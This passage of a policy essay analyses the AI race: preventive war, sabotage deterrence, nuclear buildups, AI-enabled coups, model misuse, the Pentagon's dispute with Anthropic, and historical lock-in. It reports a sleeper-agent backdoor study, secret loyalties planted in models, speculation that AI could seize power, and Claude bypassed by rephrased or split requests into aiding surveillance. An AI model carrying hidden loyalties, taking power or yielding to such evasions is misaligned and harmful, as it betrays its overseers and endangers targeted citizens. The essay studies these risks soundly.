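p × V − c > K

Suppose V is 100, p is 60% and c is 30. Attacking is then worth 30. A state that expects to keep half of what it values under a stronger rival will wait, because K is 50, which is more than 30. If it expects the rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage and take everything, K is zero and it will attack. If it is unsure which of these will happen, it will attack once it thinks the chance of such an advantage is more than 40%.

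Promises from the rival would do little to remove this motive because, as Jervis notes, even leaders committed to peace cannot bind their successors. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China is weak for the same reason.

Nuclear weapons deter such attacks by raising c. If war would cost the attacker 70 in the example, attacking is worth less than nothing, so the state will wait even if it expects to lose everything by waiting. The historical record fits this fairly well. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials in the early 1960s considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it had a bomb, but President Johnson decided against it, and China tested one in October 1964. No state has ever launched an all-out attack on a nuclear power to stop it from getting stronger.

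Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts about an attack on a rival's AI programme, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. A government that bombed its rival's data centres would have to believe that the AI inside would soon transform the balance of power, that bombing would stop it, and that the rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. At present, leaders have little reason to believe all three.

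But they might change their minds quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also point out that during the Cuban missile crisis the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over a smaller shift in power than superintelligence would bring. A country could therefore run an AI race for years with little risk of preventive war, then face a high risk in the last few months. Aschenbrenner wanted the front-runner to pause for safety during those months, which would give a frightened rival more time to act.

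Secret cyberattacks would make miscalculation in an AI race still more likely, since a country may enter a crisis without knowing that its weapons could fail. Automated launch decisions also have a precedent in the Soviet Union's partly automatic "dead hand" system for launching nuclear missiles. However, Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might help governments avoid misunderstandings, check that others were keeping to arms control agreements, and make promises that they could not later break. Such promises would remove much of the motive for preventive war. But governments would need to be able to make them before one side pulled ahead, and a race makes the two sides less likely to develop that ability together.

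### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists hope that the fear of being overtaken can promote stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI), describes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states would sabotage any rival whose bid for superintelligence threatened them. They might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Since every government would know this, none would try to dominate the rest. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

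MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence, would be a great improvement on an unrestrained race. Sabotage does much less damage than war, so a state could threaten it more believably, and rivals would not have to trust each other. MAIM would also undermine the case for racing, because a state cannot win the lead that is supposed to make the world safer if its rivals can reliably stop it. Anyone who advocates an American victory therefore has to hope that MAIM does not work, at least against the United States.

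There are good reasons to doubt that mutual sabotage would deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. They cite, among others, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argue that mutual sabotage probably would not work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who asks what would have to change for it to be a deterrent.

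Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation for a nuclear attack, which everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would have to stop a rival's research project before it finished, and it may be unable to tell from outside whether the project is a bid for superintelligence or the training of another commercial model. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making such a bid, and that spies would detect a real bid 90% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of ordinary years. Only 27% of their alarms would then be genuine, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no such threat. If it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

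Governments would also find it hard to know who had attacked them. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If stray American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory during a tense period, the Chinese government could easily mistake it for deliberate sabotage and respond.

The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide and disperse their projects, which would make them harder for others to monitor and perhaps harder for anyone to make safe. And a successful attack might only delay a project. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, Saddam Hussein expanded his nuclear programme and ran it in secret. The threat of sabotage might still deter a state from spending a fortune on a project that others could wreck. But the state would have to know in advance what its rivals would treat as a bid for dominance, and they have not yet told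 it.

A more pessimistic article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the advantage of building AGI first is so great that it would lead both Washington and Beijing to release systems they knew were unsafe. It calls this the "suicide region" and says that ignoring the risk is rational, since everybody shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gains the advantage. This reasoning is mistaken, because a shared risk still falls on the state that creates it, which makes a trust dilemma possible. The article is right, however, that nuclear deterrence will not simply carry over to AI, so governments that want that kind of stability will have to build it.

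### The nuclear buildup

The nuclear arms race has started again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

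China never joined the treaty and is building up quickly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 350 warheads at the start of 2022 and about 600 at the start of 2025. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. That would still be far fewer than the roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile or the 4,300 in the Russian one.

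The United States is planning a missile shield called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 President Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be working by the end of his term. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that interceptors in space could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, even if they had to stop only one or two missiles from a country like North Korea.

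People who favour these programmes see them as deterrence. A shield that stopped a few missiles would protect Americans from an accidental launch or a small attack, and would make it harder for North Korea to coerce the United States by threatening a single city. Without treaty limits, the United States can also prepare to deter Russia and China at the same time. China's buildup may be partly stabilising too. With only a few hundred warheads, some of them vulnerable, Beijing might feel it had to fire in a crisis before losing them. A larger force that was sure to survive would give it less reason to fire early.

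A missile shield can help an attacker more than a defender. Suppose China has 300 warheads that can reach the United States, and an American shield can stop 80% of those fired. If China attacked first with all of them, 60 would get through. If the United States struck first and destroyed 90% of them, China could fire only 30, and six would get through. Chinese planners will notice this even if no American president ever considers striking first. To land 30 warheads after such a strike, China would need an arsenal of 1,500, compared with 300 if there were no shield.

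Jervis counts a situation in which neither side can protect itself among the safer ones, because each side then has a great deal to lose if cooperation breaks down. Golden Dome, a US missile shield, is an attempt to leave that situation, and an adversary's natural response is to build more missiles. Estimates of the shield's cost suggest that those missiles might be much cheaper than the shield. If so, the United States could spend hundreds of billions of dollars and end up facing more warheads, with little gain in safety.

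A race is harder to stop when it has more competitors. Suppose the United States wants as many deployed warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on matching the United States. If Russia has 1,550 warheads and China has 600, the United States would want 2,150. Russia would then want 2,150, so the United States would need 2,750. Each round would add 600, because no set of numbers satisfies both countries. They could still settle for enough warheads to deter an attack without matching anyone, and cost may force them to.

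History does not settle which reading is right. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads and never fought each other directly, which believers in deterrence count as a success. But this is only one case, and it includes the Cuban missile crisis, when the two countries came closest to war. The crisis began when Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for America's lead in long-range ones. The American buildup after the imaginary missile gap had helped create that lead, so the arms race contributed to the crisis even if the weapons deterred a war.

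## How the power gained could be misused

An AI race could end in disaster even if the winner avoids war and keeps control of its AI, because an AI that does what it is told will also obey a tyrant. The case for racing depends on people being able to trust the winner for as long as it stays dominant. That trust would be misplaced if a small group seized power inside the winning country, or if the winner abused everyone else. The technology might also spread to people who would use it worse than the winner.

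### Seizing power at home

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs other people to obey, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly. Lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down less than three hours after Yoon announced it.

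*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let someone seize power without other people's cooperation. The need for that cooperation would probably shrink gradually and for ordinary reasons. A government might hand logistics and intelligence analysis to AI because it is cheaper and a rival is doing the same, then later use AI to fly drones, plan operations and run much of the civil service. Each job given to AI removes a person who could have refused an order, worked slowly or told a newspaper. Eventually, whoever commands the AI could use it to defeat the people who are left, or do without them, and would no longer need anyone's consent.

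If a coup needs 100 officers to obey, and each is 95% likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that they all obey is 0.6%. If AI takes over the work of 90 of them, the chance that the other ten all obey is 60%. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but copies of a single AI model are far more alike than officers are. A thousand copies will probably all obey or all refuse, and whoever trained the model may have decided which in advance.

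Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a few people could get this kind of command. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally. This might look like an ordinary chain of command until he gave an illegal order. An executive or engineer at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models it helped build. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself for a few months and use it to plan, hack and persuade while nobody else had comparable help.

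A race makes all of this easier because it gives the government a reason to automate its forces quickly and limit access to the best systems to a few people. The lead over China that advocates want could then also give the government an advantage over America's own courts, Congress and press.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant argued that an attempted coup of this kind would also make it easier for AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI to use force, and they could not easily have other people monitor it. If the AI then handed power back to them, that would at least suggest that it was under control.

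### Safeguards and their weak points

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI for a coup, and to train AI to follow them. Military AI, for example, should refuse illegal orders. They also want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most capable systems so that no leader has exclusive access.

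An instruction to obey the law gives an AI little guidance when the law is in dispute. Yoon claimed the constitution allowed him to declare martial law, so an AI soldier in Seoul would have had to choose between the president and the legislature. Many people would not want a machine to make that choice, and people who worry about losing control of AI also fear an AI that overrides its commander. Narrower rules might work better, such as never using force against the country's own legislature and never hiding an order from those entitled to see it.

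Audits have limits too, because an AI's secret loyalty could stay hidden until the day of the coup. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues produced similar behaviour in a model by training it to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

Current models also refuse harmful requests inconsistently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users linked to local security agencies in China. One of them asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a weekly report on suppressing dissent, and Claude refused. When the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target. A government that owned the model could train it not to refuse.

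Sharing access with courts, legislatures and rival agencies may be the strongest safeguard, because it does not depend on the AI's judgement. But every institution with access is another place from which someone could steal the system, so a government that fears spies will be tempted to give access to only a few.

### Dominance over other countries

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could decide which countries may build AI, what weapons they may keep and perhaps who governs them. Some of this power might be useful, since inspectors who could enter any laboratory in the world could prevent somebody from engineering a plague. But the same inspectors could also look for dissidents and trade secrets, and no other state would be strong enough to stop them.

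In a 2008 essay, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes had not lasted longer because successors lacked their predecessors' zeal, as after Stalin and Mao, and because freer countries showed people a better way to live. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand.

AI could weaken several of the forces that bring down dictatorships. If a regime has a 1% chance each year of falling to each of four threats (a succession struggle, a coup, an uprising and a foreign enemy), it has an even chance of surviving for 17 years. If AI removes the first three threats, by enforcing a dead ruler's wishes and watching everyone, the regime has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. That would be terrible but not permanent. To last indefinitely, the regime would also need to be safe from foreign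 enemies, and a decisive advantage over them would make it so. A tyranny that dominates the world is therefore much more dangerous in the long run than one that still has rivals, and a race for dominance could eliminate those rivals whichever country wins.

People who want democracies to lead believe, with good reason, that a democratic winner would be less likely to abuse this position. American voters can replace their government, judges can rule against it and newspapers can criticise it, while nobody in China can vote the Communist Party out. The United States also had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years and did not use it to conquer anyone.

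Elections protect the people who vote in them, but foreigners under a dominant democracy would depend on the goodwill of an electorate that might know little about what its government was doing to them. Britain had a parliamentary government while it ruled India without Indians' consent. The CIA helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's elected president in 1954, and because it acted in secret, American voters had no chance to object.

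A democracy can also change during a race. Harry Truman was vice-president for nearly three months without being told about the atomic bomb, and was fully briefed only after he became president. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes and into camps. The Supreme Court upheld the removal policy in 1944, and Congress did not apologise until 1988. The country eventually admitted the wrong, but only because its courts, press and elections had survived the emergency. An AI race might give a government similar reasons for secrecy and emergency powers, along with tools that made those institutions easier to ignore.

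A change in the winner's own character can cancel the benefit of winning. In the earlier illustration, racing raised the better actor's chance of victory from 60% to 80%. Let a victory by an autocracy lead to lasting tyranny 40% of the time, and a victory by a democracy 5% of the time. If the democracy holds back, the total risk of tyranny is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%

If the United States races and stays as trustworthy as before, the overall risk falls to 12%. If secrecy and hasty automation raise its own chance of misusing the power from 5% to 15%, the overall risk is 20%, slightly worse than if it had never raced. Racing breaks even when that chance is just under 14%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a comparison with China has to consider what the United States would be like when it won, as well as what it is like today.

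### Theft, copying and misuse

Even if the winner of a race is trustworthy, others may obtain and use what it builds. Hackers have already used leaked American cyber weapons against other targets. Protecting a powerful model takes time because the developer has to vet its staff, isolate its computers and restrict who can copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company afraid of falling behind has a reason to put this work off. A 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo listed 38 ways to steal or misuse model weights, from bribing employees to breaking into buildings, and found that defending the weights against the most capable states would take much more investment.

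Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company detected between December 2025 and August 2026. In Mali, a single subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order before anyone can see certain records. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed that requirement from the part of the system that compiles a file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the finished system, which runs on other models inside Mali.

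One operator in China used Claude to do the work of a team of intelligence analysts, compiling files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Taiwanese Christians. Cases like these support the first part of Davidson and colleagues' argument, because a government needed fewer engineers and analysts to watch people, so fewer people might have objected.

Anthropic relies mostly on its own evidence and says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones. Earlier reporting supports one of them. In June 2026, Anthropic banned a user it linked to the surveillance company S2T, who was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and politics. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic caught the newer project at the pilot stage and found no sign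 that the later stages had been used on real people.

The report is good evidence that dangerous abilities spread, but it offers little evidence about whether racing was the cause. Most of these users misused models that Anthropic sells to the public rather than stealing anything secret, and Anthropic would probably have sold those models in a slower race too. More time might have let it fix weaknesses in its safeguards first. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did worse when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces.

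Copying is a bigger problem for advocates of racing. Anthropic says that since February it has caught seven Chinese AI developers in further campaigns to copy Claude's abilities without permission, and that Alibaba alone collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Its complaint is partly commercial, but it also argues that a copied model gains the original's abilities without the safeguards that limit misuse. American companies that race ahead to keep AI under careful control may therefore also be supplying its abilities to less careful developers.

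### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

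Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had already explained why he wanted fewer restrictions. In a January memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he said that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He wrote that commanders had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) reported that his strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He described obstacles such as testing and contracting rules as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

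In February, Anthropic refused to drop the limits. Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values. The department replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, barring its products from defence contracts.

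The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The department had told the court that people might die if the AI refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited a case in which Claude would not help researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found the concern reasonable and held that the law did not require Anthropic to have meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

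The majority also decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety. It accepted that officials had skipped a legally required procedure, but called the error harmless (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

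The department has a point, because a commander cannot rely on a weapon that may stop working in a battle, and in a democracy elected officials, not a company's board, should decide how the army fights. Anthropic can answer that a promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does, and Congress wrote the law before AI could search through millions of people's data. Anthropic was also defending terms on which it had chosen to sell its product, and the department could have bought from another company.

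None of this proves that the government planned to misuse AI, but it does show how belief in the race undermines limits. If moving too slowly is the greatest danger, as Hegseth argues in his memo, every restriction looks like a harmful delay, and officials have little reason to ask what it might prevent. The penalty also warned other companies. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

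The ruling also complicates the safeguards against a coup. The majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations, even if the company could not access the model afterwards. Refusing illegal orders is different from refusing lawful ones, but a department that dislikes refusals may disagree with the developer about which orders are illegal. Congress could resolve this by writing such limits into law, which would bind the department whichever company it bought from.

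### What to ask about a winner

Anyone who argues that a particular country should win the AI race ought to say who could command its AI. If one leader can direct the system alone, or can secretly change whom it obeys, the country's constitution offers little protection. It would be safer if several officials from different institutions had to approve the most dangerous orders and nobody could erase the record of those orders.

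Anyone who defends an AI race or a military buildup as a safety measure should say who could refuse an illegal order, whether soldiers, engineers, the company that supplies the AI or the AI itself. The right to refuse means little if using it ruins the person or company that refuses. A government that is replacing its soldiers with machines should be able to show which people could still stop an illegal order by refusing.

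Legislators, courts and outside experts would need access to the most capable AI systems, including the secret ones, to judge them. They would also need enough skill and computing power to look for hidden loyalties. Other countries would want some access too if they were expected to live under the winner's dominance.

The last question is whether anyone could take the power back. An election does this only if the loser's AI will obey the new government, and a court order only if somebody can still enforce it. The Chinese government would do worse on most of these questions today than the American one, but what matters is how each would do right after winning.

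## How security measures create lasting hazards

A country can win a race, keep its own institutions intact and still leave the world more dangerous, because weapons and policies often outlast the emergency that justified them. Governments usually judge a security measure by its effects over the next few years, but the harm may come much later, after rivals have copied the measure, thieves have stolen it, or officials have found they can no longer give it up. Any existential risk from such harms belongs in C in the earlier inequality, but it is easy to leave out because the people making the decision will probably have left office before the harm occurs.

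### Several warheads on one missile

In the 1960s American engineers developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes two reasons for the programme. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and extra warheads could overwhelm it. MIRVs were also cheap, because the United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based missiles and could double or triple their warheads without building more silos.

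MIRVs were dangerous because they made it easier to destroy missiles on the ground. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each silo.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles it destroys | Missiles it has left | Missiles its victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 3 | 667 | 1,000 | 333 | 0 |
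| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |

A country whose land-based missiles carry one warhead each uses them up by attacking, but with three warheads per missile it can destroy its victim's land-based force and still have a third of its own left. Bombers and submarines would have survived such an attack, so neither superpower could have escaped retaliation. But each had a new reason to fire its land-based missiles early in a crisis, before they could be destroyed.

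American officials knew the dangers of MIRVs before they deployed any. In January 1968 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, warned President Johnson that accurate Soviet MIRVs could destroy American missiles in their silos. In June 1969, 45 members of Congress said that it would be too late to contain the weapons once the United States had finished its tests. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, told President Nixon's National Security Council that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

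They also knew that time was short. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads its missiles carried. Checking would have required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union would not admit. A ban on MIRVs therefore had to come before either side had tested them enough to trust them. The United States began testing them in August 1968 and deployed the first in 1970.

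Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger went ahead because they hoped to regain some of America's lost nuclear superiority. In June 1972, when the United States had about 5,900 warheads on long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 3,700, Kissinger assured senators that America would keep its lead. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year. Its missiles were larger and could carry more. According to the US Department of Defense's official history, a couple of hundred of them could have wiped out America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet forces, later concluded from Soviet documents that the missiles were less accurate than American intelligence had believed. But American leaders in the 1970s had to plan for the threat they thought they faced, which their own programme had encouraged.

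In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Five years later he told the Senate that the United States and the Soviet Union would both have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) finds his accounts a bit disingenuous, because he had sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 explaining the danger to American missiles. He seems to have understood the problem and judged that the advantage of MIRVs was worth it.

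Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long defend that judgement in a chapter of *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016). They argue that American leaders feared the Soviet Union would seem to be winning, which might embolden Moscow and unsettle America's allies. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year at the time. They might also have refused a ban on MIRVs, which, like the Baruch Plan, would have left the Americans ahead, since only the Americans had tested the weapon. Washington never really found out, because the ban it offered included inspections of Soviet air defence sites. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, wrote that the Americans had known Moscow would refuse.

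Even if the decision was reasonable in 1970, the weapons long outlasted the four-year advantage they gave. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. This removed the original reason for MIRVs, but both countries kept building them and did not agree to start reversing the buildup until 1991. *The Second Coming of MIRVs* (Peterson, 2016) explains that the United States cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each to give countries less reason to strike first. The United States finished these cuts in 2014, by which time China was putting several warheads on its DF-5B missile. The Stimson Center's *China’s Deployment of MIRVs Risks Ratcheting Up Nuclear Competition in Asia* predicted that India and Pakistan would probably follow, and India tested a missile with multiple warheads in March 2024.

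### A hacking tool that got out

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an intruder take over a computer through a network without its user clicking on anything. The agency wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit the flaw. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and had gathered a remarkable amount of intelligence with it. They had also discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft.

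The US National Security Agency told Microsoft about the flaw behind its hacking tool EternalBlue only after learning that someone might have stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, when many organisations had not yet installed the patch.

In May, hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England and, by the British government's estimate, cost the National Health Service £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage reach $4 billion or more. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

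NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June, did even more harm. It spread far beyond Ukraine and shut down companies such as the shipping line Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, but it also stole passwords and could use them to infect machines that had been patched against EternalBlue.

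The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret was easier to defend than the result suggests. A 2017 RAND study found that, in a typical year, outsiders discover and disclose only about 5.7% of the flaws in a secret collection like the NSA's. At that rate, the chance that somebody else would disclose a given flaw within five years was about 25%. An official might conclude that telling Microsoft would give up a valuable source of intelligence for a modest gain in safety.

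That reasoning leaves out theft, which gave the finished tool to people who might never have found the flaw. It also leaves out most of the people the decision later harmed, including British patients and Ukrainian businesses, who had no say in it. They may have benefited from some of the intelligence, but outsiders can't judge how much because the benefits are secret. Governments will face this choice more often as AI gets better at finding such flaws. A state that leads in AI could repair the world's software or collect tools like EternalBlue, and its intelligence agencies will have strong reasons to prefer collecting them.

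### Giving up germ weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because his government worried that perfecting them would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had little to gain from them, since germs were unreliable on a battlefield and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

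The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, including through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

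American restraint may have failed partly because the Soviets could not see it. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later wrote that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If Soviet leaders believed these reports, the United States had lost much of the benefit of its example. Soviet leaders may also have wanted the weapons regardless of what the United States did.

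This does not mean the United States should have kept its biological weapons programme. Nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet germ attack, and an American stockpile would have created more opportunities for accidents and theft. Even the defensive research America kept was a hazard. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI traced the spores to a US Army laboratory and blamed a scientist there, who killed himself before he could be tried.

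The United States could give up germ weapons without inspections because, in Jervis's terms, it could have survived another country's cheating. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive would need inspections before agreeing to stop developing it.

### Why the bomb stayed

The case for controlling a dangerous weapon early is even clearer for the atomic bomb, which nobody has managed to abolish. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (European Journal of International Relations, 2026), Rendall asks why states failed to control the bomb when it was new and why control became harder later. Macrosecuritisation means getting people to treat something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures.

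His summary for a general audience, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two main reasons. The first is the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people then disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, they have come to depend on it. After 1945, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

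By the 1960s, getting rid of nuclear weapons would have meant undoing many arrangements that relied on them. The United States, for example, had implied that it would keep forces in West Germany indefinitely so that the West Germans would never build a bomb. If it had withdrawn its nuclear protection, West Germany might have become a nuclear power.

The second reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major war rarer but far worse when it comes, and people tend to neglect rare, severe dangers. If the risk of an American-Russian nuclear war is 0.38% a year, as Rethink Priorities estimates, a president faces about a 1.5% chance of one during a four-year term. He can leave the problem to his successor, who will face the same odds. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", one that passes most of its risk to later generations.

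Voters put little pressure on politicians to act. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think they have a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war, but most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, and one they could do nothing about.

Rendall expects the same thing to happen with other technologies. If governments cooled the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, they might feel free to go on burning fossil fuels. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, temperatures could soar. AI may be similar. Rendall thinks aligning AI may be less like curing polio than like curing all disease, and that even a solution might not last. In that case, the winner of an AI race would have to keep running the risk from superintelligence,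 which many people expect to end once somebody solves alignment. Rendall and colleagues add that early success with alignment could breed complacency, as decades without nuclear war have done.

Lock-in is not always permanent. South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs around 1990, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But South Africa gave up its bombs when it no longer feared a Soviet-backed attack, and the larger nuclear powers have kept enough weapons to destroy one another. Rendall's first reason explains the bomb better than it explains MIRVs, whose danger American officials understood before deployment. Knowing about a hazard early may do little good if the people who know about it also expect to gain an advantage by creating it.

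### Cutting off China's chips

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them, to slow China's progress in military technology and AI. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Critics warned from the start that the controls would push China to make its own chips, leaving the United States with nothing to withhold.

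There is now a good deal of evidence for this warning:

- In August 2023 Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many experts had expected.
- In May 2024 China set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its chip industry.
- In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.
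- Two months later Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that China most needs for making advanced chips. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 a realistic date.

China also copied the method in October 2025, when it announced controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. The rules covered foreign goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese material, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended the controls for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping, but it had shown that it could retaliate.

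However, China still has far to go. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's that year and only 2% in 2027. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so it would have built up its industry anyway, and the export controls can only have changed how fast it did so.

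Both sides could be right, because the benefit of controls comes before the harm. Suppose that controls keep China short of chips until 2033, and that without them China would have relied on American chips until 2040. If the most dangerous stage of AI development comes in 2029, the controls help the United States when it matters. If that stage comes in 2036, the United States will have lost the power to cut China off, because of the controls, when it most wants to use it. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason to support controls than people who expect it later.

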